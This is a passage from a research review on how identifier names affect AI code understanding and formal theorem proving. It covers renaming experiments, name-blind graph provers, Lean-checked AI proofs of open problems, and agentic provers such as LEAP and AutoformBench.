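| Original | 43.3% | 37.5% |
| Uninformative | 21.3% | 52.5% |
| Misleading | 26.2% | 50.0% |

Each percentage comes from only 47 to 67 answers to ten functions, so the Python improvement could easily be chance, though the JavaScript decline is less likely to be. Even with the languages combined, the margin of error for the effect of misleading names is about 12 percentage points either way. People might therefore lose as much accuracy as the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, which lost 12 points on the same functions.

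The study may also understate how much names help people, because Nguyen and colleagues replaced the function's name with a neutral one even in the "original" version. Shen and colleagues found that renaming a function hurt summaries more than renaming a parameter or a local variable.

Renaming slowed the students, who took an average of 140 seconds per question with the original names and about a minute longer with any kind of obfuscation. With misleading names, correct answers tended to take longer than wrong ones, perhaps because students who answered quickly had trusted the names. Like the students, Li's models took longer after renaming.

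In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (June 2026), Le and colleagues tested whether the questions that were hard for the students were also hard for the models. They compared the two groups' accuracy on each version of each function, including versions with a rearranged order of execution. For the four reasoning models, the correlation with the students' accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the other three models, it was between 0.02 and 0.10, indistinguishable from zero.

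Low scores alone can't explain this difference, since the model that agreed best with the students, Phi-4 Mini, answered only about 4% of questions correctly. The students' data are noisy, with about six answers per version, so the true agreement may be stronger than the correlations suggest. But the comparison is weak evidence about names in particular, because long functions with many branches are hard for students and models alike, and that alone could produce a correlation. The models also had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones.

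Students with more than a year's experience in the language scored 40% with the original names and 56% with misleading ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that obviously wrong names made the students check the code more carefully. No model showed a similar improvement. However, the students' 56% seems to represent just 15 correct answers out of 27, so the increase could easily be chance.

### Correct comments beside wrong names

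A model can use a wrong name in its output without misunderstanding the code. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed a program that called a repelling force `attraction`. It kept the wrong name in all 12 runs that tested different prompts, including nine with instructions to check the names. In 15 of 17 runs, it also wrote a comment that described the force correctly. When asked to write a fresh version instead, it used the wrong name in only one of five runs. These results come from one main model and two programs.

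### The same controls for formal proofs

Scrambling would be a much harsher test in Lean than in Asjad's experiment. For example, consistent renaming might turn the theorem that (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) for all natural numbers into (c + a) + b = c + (a + b), which is the same theorem. Scrambling the variables might give (b + b) + a = c + (a + b), which is false when b is 1 and c is 0. Scrambling the definitions and operators as well would usually produce text that Lean rejects before any proof begins.

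A model that tracks the variables should detect that the scrambled statement is false. If it writes the usual proof anyway, it is probably responding to the statement's general appearance. The experimenter could mix in some true statements and ask the model to prove or disprove each one, and Lean could check both kinds of answer. Unlike renaming, this test could reveal that a model relies on a theorem's familiar shape.

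The consistency of a renaming is also easy to check in Lean, because its kernel ignores the names of bound variables. An experimenter could restore the original names of any renamed definitions and lemmas, compile both statements and compare the results. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* used a GPT model to rename variables, and this check would catch any variables the model had mixed up.

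Asjad's chance level would be useful too. An experimenter could try each proof a model writes on other theorems, with the names adjusted. If stock proofs by induction and `simp` solved many of them, a high score after renaming would show only that the theorems were easy. This matters for the Natural Number Game because a simple search program can solve most of it.

The effect of names may also be smaller when a model can test its ideas. In *Capture the Flags* (2026), renaming every identifier had little effect on how many security puzzles the models solved. The models worked as agents, so they could probably learn what some of the code did by running it. An agent with access to Lean can try a tactic and look at the new goal. Comparing the same prover with and without that access, on both original and renamed identifiers, would show how much the access reduces the effect of names.

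Nobody seems to have tested experienced Lean users on the renamed theorems that the models were given. If these users also took much longer but still found the proofs, a similar slowdown in a model would be weak evidence of memorisation.

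## Provers designed to ignore names

A prover that never receives names cannot depend on them. Between 2019 and 2023, several groups built such systems by turning formulas into graphs whose nodes carry no names. These systems solved far more problems than the same provers without learning, so a model can give useful guidance without names. But leaving names out has a drawback, and the models still depend on the style of the library they trained on.

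Most of these systems guide automated first-order provers such as E and Vampire. Such a prover turns the axioms and the negated conjecture into clauses (basic statements joined by "or") and combines them into new clauses until it reaches a contradiction. It soon has far more clauses than it can process, so its success depends heavily on which one it processes next. A learned model can make that choice.

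One reason to ignore names is that provers invent new symbols as they prepare the clauses. For example, "For every x there is a larger y" becomes x < sk(x), where `sk` is a new function that picks the y. In *Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning*, Olšák, Kaliszyk and Urban (2019) found that invented symbols made up almost 40% of the symbols in a dataset from Mizar, a large library of formal mathematics. Names don't help in TPTP, the standard problem collection for these provers, either. Suda (2025) points out in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* that it is pure coincidence when the same name appears in two of its problems.

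### Two formulas with one graph

The formulas x + 0 = x and x × 1 = x differ only in their symbols. Olšák and colleagues' method represents each formula as a graph with eight nodes. The last column shows everything the network receives about a node at the start.

| Node in the first graph | Node in the second graph | Starting information |
|---|---|---|
| the whole clause | the whole clause | clause |
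| x + 0 = x | x × 1 = x | basic statement |
| x + 0 | x × 1 | term |
| 0, as a term | 1, as a term | term |
| x | x | variable |
| the symbol + | the symbol × | function |
| the symbol 0 | the symbol 1 | function |
| the symbol = | the symbol = | relation |

Edges record the formula's structure. One edge joins the symbol + to the term x + 0 and to its two arguments, in order. Another joins = to the basic statement and its two sides. If + occurred elsewhere in the problem, the new edge would connect to the same + node, so the graph records that both occurrences are the same symbol without storing its name.

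Each node starts with a list of numbers, called a vector, that depends only on its type. The network then updates the vectors in rounds, a process called message passing. In each round, it combines each node's vector with a summary of the neighbours' vectors, using weights learned in training. After one round, the vector for + reflects that the function takes a variable and another term. After two, it also reflects where x + 0 stands in the equation.

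Matching nodes in the two graphs start with equal vectors. Each round keeps these vectors equal, because the nodes' neighbours also match and the update rule is the same. The final output is therefore the same for both formulas, and for any other consistent renaming. The network also gives equivalent output if someone replaces a relation by its negation throughout, such as "is empty" by "is not non-empty".

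A real problem has more axioms, which usually distinguish the symbols. For example, adding x × 0 = 0 gives × an edge pattern that + lacks. But the graph network has only the clauses it is given, so it misses anything the axioms leave out. A model that reads "+" can also use what it learned about addition elsewhere.

The graph also loses some structure. It stores arguments as neighbouring pairs, so f(a, b, a) gives the pairs (a, b) and (b, a). f(b, a, b) gives the same two pairs, so the network can't tell the two terms apart. Olšák and colleagues accepted this loss, which doesn't affect functions of two arguments.

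### Recovering the names

Olšák and colleagues also trained the network to guess the missing names. It identified 65% of the original symbols on test problems, while always guessing the most common symbol would be right about 3% of the time. It named every symbol correctly for 544 of 3,252 conjectures.

Its mistakes were often reasonable. It confused 0 with 1, real numbers with complex numbers, and union with intersection. For the theorem

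(X ∩ Y) ∪ (Y ∩ Z) ∪ (Z ∩ X) = (X ∪ Y) ∩ (Y ∪ Z) ∩ (Z ∪ X)

its best guess was correct and its second guess swapped ∪ and ∩, which gives the same equation with its sides exchanged.

Li found no sign that the models playing the scrambled Natural Number Game had recognised arithmetic under its new names. But a small network that had never received a name could recognise most symbols of a familiar library from structure alone. A large language model may well be able to do the same, so its success after obfuscation doesn't show that the mathematics was unfamiliar to it.

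### Problems solved on Mizar

Olšák and colleagues tested their network by using it to guide leanCoP, a small prover that builds a tree of cases and must choose an axiom for each open branch. Without learned guidance, leanCoP solved 5,105 Mizar problems. After one round of training, it solved 13,300 with the name-blind network and 8,920 with an earlier system whose hand-designed features included symbol names. After three rounds, the totals were 14,002 and 10,959.

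The name-blind system clearly performed better, but it also used a different kind of model, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of names. The search limits were also set in steps rather than seconds, which favours a slower model that makes better choices.

In *ENIGMA Anonymous*, Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues (2020) guided the prover E on 57,880 Mizar problems with two name-blind methods, allowing ten seconds per problem. One method was Olšák's graph network, and the other used decision trees, which classify a clause by a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. To hide names from the trees, they replaced each function name with a symbol showing only its number of arguments. The terms h(g(a)) and h(h(a)) therefore both become f1(f1(f0)), though extra features that count repeated symbols partly restore the difference.

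E solved 14,966 problems unguided, 23,262 when guided by the network and 24,347 when guided by the trees. The models trained on proofs from the same collection, but they couldn't have memorized the first proof of any newly solved problem, because the training data didn't yet contain a proof of it.

The name-blind trees also did better than the group's earlier trees, which used names. Jakubův and colleagues attribute the improvement mostly to more careful tuning and the new features. So removing names did no obvious harm, but we can't conclude that it helped.

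They don't report how many problems the name-using trees solved that the name-blind trees didn't, or the reverse. Their overlap figures compare the two name-blind methods, the trees and the network. Six versions of the trees solved about 1,700 problems that no version of the network did, and six versions of the network solved about 3,000 that no version of the trees did. Even between two networks with different settings, one solved 1,976 problems that the other didn't, so a difference of that size between a name-using and a name-blind prover would be weak evidence about the effect of names.

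### Does ignoring names help in a new field?

One argument for ignoring names is that it should help a model transfer to mathematics with a different vocabulary. Fokoue, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An Ensemble Approach for Automated Theorem Proving* with NIAGRA, another system that guides E.

If a network processes each clause separately to save time and ignores names, it has no way to connect a symbol in one clause to the same symbol in another. NIAGRA addresses this by first running its network once on a graph of the whole problem, which gives every symbol a vector based on all the axioms about it. It then uses these vectors as starting values when it evaluates single clauses.

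The table shows the percentage of problems solved when training and testing used different collections. MPTP and M2K both come from Mizar, and TPTP covers many fields.

| Trained on | Tested on | NIAGRA without the whole-problem graph | NIAGRA | E with its usual heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2K | MPTP | 59.1 | 64.5 | 63.7 |
| TPTP | MPTP | 39.1 | 48.7 | 63.7 |
| MPTP | M2K | 90.4 | 93.5 | 97.0 |
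| TPTP | M2K | 82.0 | 86.6 | 97.0 |
| MPTP | TPTP | 47.2 | 50.8 | 81.5 |
| M2K | TPTP | 50.6 | 53.6 | 81.5 |

Both versions of NIAGRA ignore names, so the improvement between them comes from the whole-problem graph. Some learning carried over to problems from a different source. On M2K, NIAGRA solved 68.8% of problems at the start of training, and a version trained only on TPTP solved 86.6%. But whenever the training and test problems came from different sources, NIAGRA did worse than E with its developers' hand-written heuristics.

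Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026) found the same thing in a larger experiment, reported in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*. They trained a name-blind network to guide Vampire, which doubled the number of problems solved from 1,543 to 3,101 on a set of 5,000 unseen Mizar problems. It also raised the totals on problems from the proof assistants Isabelle (2,178 to 2,715) and Coq (399 to 772). With one exception, models tested on a different library from the one they were trained on solved fewer problems than unguided Vampire. The exception was a model trained on TPTP and tested on Mizar, and its advantage disappeared once they removed the 1,840 Mizar problems that TPTP contains.

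Chvalovský and colleagues suspect that the models adapted to how each library's export encodes problems, though they haven't confirmed this by studying individual proofs. For example, the Mizar export states an object's type as an extra condition, while the Isabelle export attaches a tag to the term. Training one model on all four collections took 17 days and nearly removed the problem, as one would expect if the model had only needed to see each encoding.

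A model can thus depend on the surface form of its problems without using any names. Such a model would score perfectly on success invariance in a renaming experiment, which would not detect this dependence.

### Evidence that names help

*Passport* (Sanchez-Stern, First and colleagues, 2022) took the opposite approach and added names to systems that had ignored them. It works in Coq, proposing one tactic at a time. It gives common identifiers their own codes, splits names into parts, and records the file and module each definition comes from.

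Splitting names into parts helps because Coq's library calls addition `plus` for natural numbers and `Rplus` for real numbers. The same two-tactic proof shows that r1 = r2 implies r + r1 = r + r2 for both kinds of number. A model that recognises `plus` inside `Rplus` can reuse the proof.

On 10,782 theorems from projects outside the training data, Passport's additions increased the number proved by 29%, 14% and 33% for three base models. The first model proved 304 more theorems, which raised its success rate from about 10% to about 12.5%. Together, the three models with the additions proved 38% more theorems than the three base models, which proved 1,259. All six models together proved 1,820, but they had twice as many attempts as the base models alone.

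The gain depended on the kind of name. Adding only local variable names increased the number of theorems proved by 0.5%, about as much as chance variation between training runs. Constructor names (such as `S`, which gives the next natural number in Coq) added 8%, and names of other global definitions added 16%. This is consistent with alpha-renaming, which changes only local names, having less effect than replacing the mathematical vocabulary.

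However, these gains overstate the value of meaningful names. The base models recorded only each identifier's kind, so they couldn't distinguish addition from multiplication. Much of the improvement may come from telling symbols apart, which a graph network can do without names. The effect of splitting names into parts was smaller, at 7%, and is a better guide to the value of their meaning.

*Graph2Tac* (Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues, 2024) supports this interpretation. It presents a graph network for Coq that learns a vector for each definition in its training data. For a new definition, the network computes a vector from the definition's own graph. Computing vectors for new definitions raised the share of theorems proved within ten minutes, in unseen Coq packages, from 17.4% to 26.1%. Adding the names of definitions lowered the share to 24.1%.

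Blaauwbroek and colleagues wonder whether names made the training task too easy, so that the network learned less from the definitions. They trained only one model of each kind, so the two-point difference may also be due to chance. Either way, names seem to help much less when the model has the definition. That may be why the missing definitions and lemmas mattered so much in Tao's exercises, where the names were still informative.

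Leaving names out caused one problem. Coq defines the truth values as a type with two members, and only their names distinguish `true` from `false` in the definition. Without names, the network computes the same vector for both. It also computes the same vector for "and" and "or", because swapping `true` and `false` in the definition of one gives the other. The effect is limited because the network normally keeps separate learned vectors for definitions from its training data. When Blaauwbroek and colleagues recomputed all the vectors from the definitions, the version without names did worse than before, while the version with names did as well.

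### After language models took over

Text-based LLM provers have since moved far ahead on hard problems. Aleph solved all of PutnamBench, and no name-blind graph prover seems to have a competitive published score on it. Names explain only a small part of this gap. It exists mostly because the graph systems choose among existing clauses or lemmas, while an LLM prover can write a plan, state a new intermediate result, and use what it learned from informal mathematics.

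Graph provers are still useful for small, routine goals because they are fast and need little computing power. *Nazrin* (Aniva, Oikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean prover that can propose thousands of tactics per minute on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. Its graph drops variable names but keeps a learned vector for each known library constant. With 15 seconds per theorem, it proved 57% of a sample from Lean's standard library and 34% of a Mathlib sample. These scores overstate its ability because Aniva and colleagues gave it exactly the lemmas it needed and tested it only on theorems whose known proofs they could convert into its basic tactics. The conversion worked for about 58% of the theorems they tried.

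*Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) combines the two approaches. It uses a language model to pick relevant lemmas based on their text, then passes them to a hammer, a tool that hands a goal to automated provers. The language model can use names to search the library, but the proof search doesn't depend on them.

Petrovčič, Narváez and Todorovski (2025), in *Combining Textual and Structural Information for Premise Selection in Lean*, instead combined both kinds of information in one model. They started with vectors computed from the text of each lemma and refined them with a graph of which results refer to which. The share of needed lemmas that appeared in the model's top ten suggestions rose from 39.6% to 50.3%. But removing either half of the graph left the results about the same or slightly better, so they acknowledge that the improvement may come from changes in training.

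A third approach changes how a language model represents names. In *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol (2024) gave every interchangeable symbol a vector with a shared part and a random part. The random part distinguishes the symbols but carries no meaning. On small logic tasks, this model handled unseen symbols better than one trained on randomly renamed examples, a method similar to EvolProver's training on restated theorems.

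*Names Don't Matter* (2026) has the same aim and separates interchangeable tokens, such as bound variables, from tokens with a fixed identity. In Lean, such a model could ignore whether a variable is called `n` or `u` while still treating `add_comm` as a meaningful name. Passport's results suggest that this distinction is sensible, since local variable names added almost nothing there and definition names added much more.

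## Proofs of open problems, which had no earlier proof to recall

A model may recognise an old theorem even after its identifiers are renamed. In autumn 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems, and Lean checked the proofs. No earlier proofs existed, so memorised proofs can't explain these successes. The results are much weaker evidence about whether provers depend on familiar names, because the systems were given the problems in their usual vocabulary and could draw on everything mathematicians had written about them.

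### The new results

On 18 October, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture implies that a wave coming to a focus can stay extremely concentrated only briefly. The Lean version followed the next day, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a news report on OpenAI's announcement. People had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension, and its key step is constructing a new auxiliary differential equation. It also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, since both follow from local smoothing.

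In the same announcement, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, also checked in Lean. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Most researchers believed it, and hundreds of papers assumed it.

The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. This 1859 conjecture limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. In early December, OpenAI added a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.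 Lean accepted the central theorem, while the six accompanying papers contain broader results, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

### What the missing proofs rule out

A model can recall a proof only if someone wrote it before the model's training ended. Nobody had proved these theorems before the systems did, and Lean accepted their proofs, so those proofs must not have been in the training data.

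The argument holds only if there was no earlier proof, which is worth checking. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, but the model had only found published solutions. An obscure problem may have an overlooked proof, though this is very unlikely for the Riemann hypothesis, which number theorists have watched closely for over a century.

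A familiar name also can't remind a model that an open conjecture is true, because nobody knew whether it was. In the case of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the literature would have pointed it in the wrong direction. A model that simply followed the usual associations of that name would have treated the hypothesis as true and built on it. (A prompt can tell a model to look for a refutation, so this doesn't show that the model overcame those associations by itself.)

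A system proving an open problem could still recall known lemmas and methods. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis refers to the zeta function by its usual name, which connects it to more than 150 years of research. For local smoothing, the system had a proof a day before it had the Lean version, so it probably found the proof mostly in ordinary mathematical language, where familiar terms were available throughout.

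### How much came from the literature

Mathematicians who know the problems describe proofs that build heavily on earlier work. For example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a theorem about quantum games in which two players who can't communicate answer a referee's questions. The theorem shows that their chance of winning many copies of a game at once falls exponentially with the number of copies. Henry Yuen had proved a weaker, polynomial rate in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that the new proof starts where the 2016 paper left off and uses techniques that specialists in other fields probably knew. Yuen had also tried the problem on GPT-5.5 a month earlier, without much progress.

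Anthropic gives a similar account of a result that preceded the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a certain line. A research version of Claude raised the proportion known to lie there from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, and Anthropic acknowledges that this result drew on decades of earlier research. Torres reports a comment by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio that the later proof of the full hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

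That proof also involved a lot of human help, with Alpöge working with Claude for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore less direct evidence about what a model can do alone than the hundreds of results OpenAI released on 6 October, most of which came from a single prompt.

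Those October results were a selection, however. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. The solved problems may have been the ones that existing methods could almost solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects more "hard" problems to have easy solutions, since a reputation for difficulty can keep people from trying. The same article describes one OpenAI proof as combining methods people had already used.

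None of this makes the proofs less valid, but a system might solve an open problem and still depend heavily on names to find the relevant methods.

### A famous name on the wrong statement

Names can also mislead the people who read an AI's proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives the example of a Lean statement called `FermatsLastTheorem`. It asserts that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n ≥ 3. Lean accepts it as a statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

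Nobody could prove that version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A true statement that is weaker than its name suggests is more dangerous. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Buzzard estimates that about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. For instance, the code for a paper on Lech's conjecture proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

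The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers put that statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had exactly the same statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof.

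### How LEAP builds a proof

The systems behind these results are agents that can run Lean, correct their drafts, search the library and keep the lemmas they have proved. Most provers in the renaming experiments instead wrote each proof in one pass, without seeing error messages. OpenAI used such agents on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 agents found a solution that breaks down, and that Lean verified the result.

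*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller system in enough detail to show how this works. The system, also called LEAP, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model with no special training in Lean. It first writes an informal proof, translates it into Lean and revises the Lean version using the compiler's messages. If that fails, it proposes lemmas that would make the goal easier, proves the goal from them and leaves proving the lemmas for later.

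The Natural Number Game under nonsense names gives a simple illustration. Suppose the goal is a + b = b + a, which now reads `a tarp b = b tarp a`. A system like LEAP could write this sketch in the game's dialect:

```
theorem left_qel (n : Vok) : qel tarp n = n := by sorry
theorem left_brin (a b : Vok) :
    brin a tarp b = brin (a tarp b) := by sorry

theorem swap (a b : Vok) : a tarp b = b tarp a := by
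  induction b with d hd
  · rw [mipt, left_qel]
    rfl
  · rw [zuft, left_brin, hd]
    rfl
```

Lean can check that `swap` follows from the two lemmas before anyone has proved them. The system then works on each lemma separately. If `left_brin` is too hard, the system can split it again or try another sketch. It stores every lemma in a shared graph, so it can use `left_qel` in a later argument without proving it again.

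In a second check, a language model judges whether the proposed lemmas make the problem easier, since a sketch can be correct but useless. Without this check, the system once unfolded some definitions, folded them back and proposed the original goal as a new lemma under a different name. It repeated this step until it ran out of budget. A program that compared the statements and ignored their names could have caught this mistake.

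Kung and colleagues tested LEAP on 60 olympiad-style problems, split evenly between an easier "Basic" set and an "Advanced" set. The table shows how many each system solved. Aristotle, a system with specialised proving components, had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

| System | Basic (30) | Advanced (30) | Total (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, 128 single-pass attempts | 3 | 0 | 3 |
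| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 single-pass attempts | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Aristotle, two runs | 23 | 6 | 29 |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | 22 | 12 | 34 |
| LEAP, two runs | 25 | 17 | 42 |

LEAP solved 70% of the problems. Kung and colleagues put the general models' baseline at under 10%, although Gemini solved 7 out of 60, which is nearly 12%. The comparison also involves unequal amounts of compute, since one LEAP run can call the model a great many times.

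In a separate, clearer test of feedback, Gemini solved 11 of the Basic problems with one attempt and up to 20 revisions, compared with 6 in 128 independent attempts. Goedel-Prover solved 2 with revisions and 3 with independent attempts. The specialised prover apparently couldn't use the error messages, so results for single-pass provers may not reliably predict how renaming would affect a general model working as an agent.

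LEAP also solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, while Gemini alone solved none in 128 attempts at each. If Gemini had memorised Lean proofs of these problems, it should have written out at least one. Remembering an informal proof wouldn't have been enough, judging by the olympiad problems. When Kung and colleagues put a correct informal proof in the prompt, Gemini still solved only 20.0% of the Basic set and 3.3% of the Advanced set in 128 attempts.

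### When the library lacks the definitions

*AutoformBench*, which Meta released in November 2026, tests agents on mathematics that Mathlib doesn't fully cover. It has 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources, mainly university lecture notes. Human experts wrote the Lean statements and the definitions they need. An agent receives these and the source's informal proof, and must write the Lean proof and anything else the proof requires. It can edit files, run Lean and search Mathlib, with a budget of $200 per task.

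| Model | Tasks solved | Share of 341 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 44% |

These agents can build up a theory around unfamiliar definitions, which the provers tested on Tao's exercises mostly couldn't do. Astra's successful solutions used a median of 24 new definitions and lemmas, and this supporting material made up 94% of the code that the proofs relied on. The more code Astra needed for a task, the fewer models tended to solve it, with a rank correlation of −0.84. The models did not seem to specialise in particular fields. Meta's researchers conclude that building the missing material is the main difficulty.

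That is probably right, though code length is an imperfect measure of it. A difficult proof takes more code even if the library is complete, and a model may split one long argument into many lemmas for convenience. A better test would be to supply the missing lemmas and count how many more tasks the agents solved, as *VeriBase* did for proofs about programs.

Knowing the informal argument is not enough to solve these tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash received the textbook proof and all the definitions in a single request, with no tools and no chance to revise. Of the 230 tasks with one gap to fill, Sol solved 6 and Gemini solved 3. When they worked as agents, they solved 163 and 148.

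Most of that difference seems to come from being able to run Lean. On a sample of 72 tasks, Sol solved 43 or 44 with all its tools, 44 without the search engine Loogle, and only 4 when it couldn't run Lean. Gemini solved between 36 and 38 with all its tools, 35 without Loogle, and 1 without Lean. The agents could still search Mathlib's files as text without Loogle, so these results don't show that they could have managed without looking up lemmas. In the instructions for their system, AIPROVER, Jana and colleagues list invented lemma names first among the three mistakes behind most failures, and tell the agent to search instead of guessing.

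Removing the textbook made almost no difference. In separate runs on all 341 tasks, Opus 5 solved 204 with it and 200 without it, while Gemini solved 136 with it and 133 without it. Meta's researchers attribute this to the models' strong mathematical knowledge. The sources are public, so that knowledge may include the textbook's proofs. The models could therefore have recalled informal proofs for these tasks, unlike for the open problems, although the agent still has to do most of the formalising.

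### What renaming might do to an agent

Neither *AutoformBench* nor *LEAP* measures the effect of names. Their ablations remove one part of a system at a time (tools, the textbook, shared lemmas or the reviewer) but do not change the identifiers.

Renaming would probably lower an agent's final score less than a single-pass prover's, because the agent can correct miscopied names and can also, in effect, undo the renaming. Once it suspects that `tarp` is addition, it can prove the usual laws, give them sensible names and even define ordinary notation for the rest of the proof. The main effect of renaming would then be that the agent uses more tokens before it recognises the theory.

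The loss could be larger in research mathematics. A model would probably recognise the zeta function from its definition under any name. With a less famous object, the model may need the name to find the three or four papers that matter, and might otherwise have to rediscover their contents.

*AutoformBench* would be a practical benchmark for testing this. When the researchers ran Sol and Gemini three times on the sample of 72 tasks, each model got the same result every time on 69. With so little random variation, a drop of six or seven tasks after renaming would be noticeable. A run costs about $41 on average, so one pass through the sample would cost roughly $3,000. The experimenter would have to remove the textbook, because it would give away the original names, but the agents hardly seem to need it. Renaming only the local definitions would change too little, because in the typical task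 that Astra solved, about 65% of the definitions mentioned directly in the statement came from Mathlib.

Those tasks would still have familiar proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a challenge in which experts set ten research problems that they had already solved, including at least a couple that had been open for years. If the setters keep their solutions private, a model can't have memorised them, but the experimenter still knows that each problem has a proof. Giving agents Lean versions of such problems under both familiar and unfamiliar names would test how much the agents depend on names when they have no memorised proof to recall.
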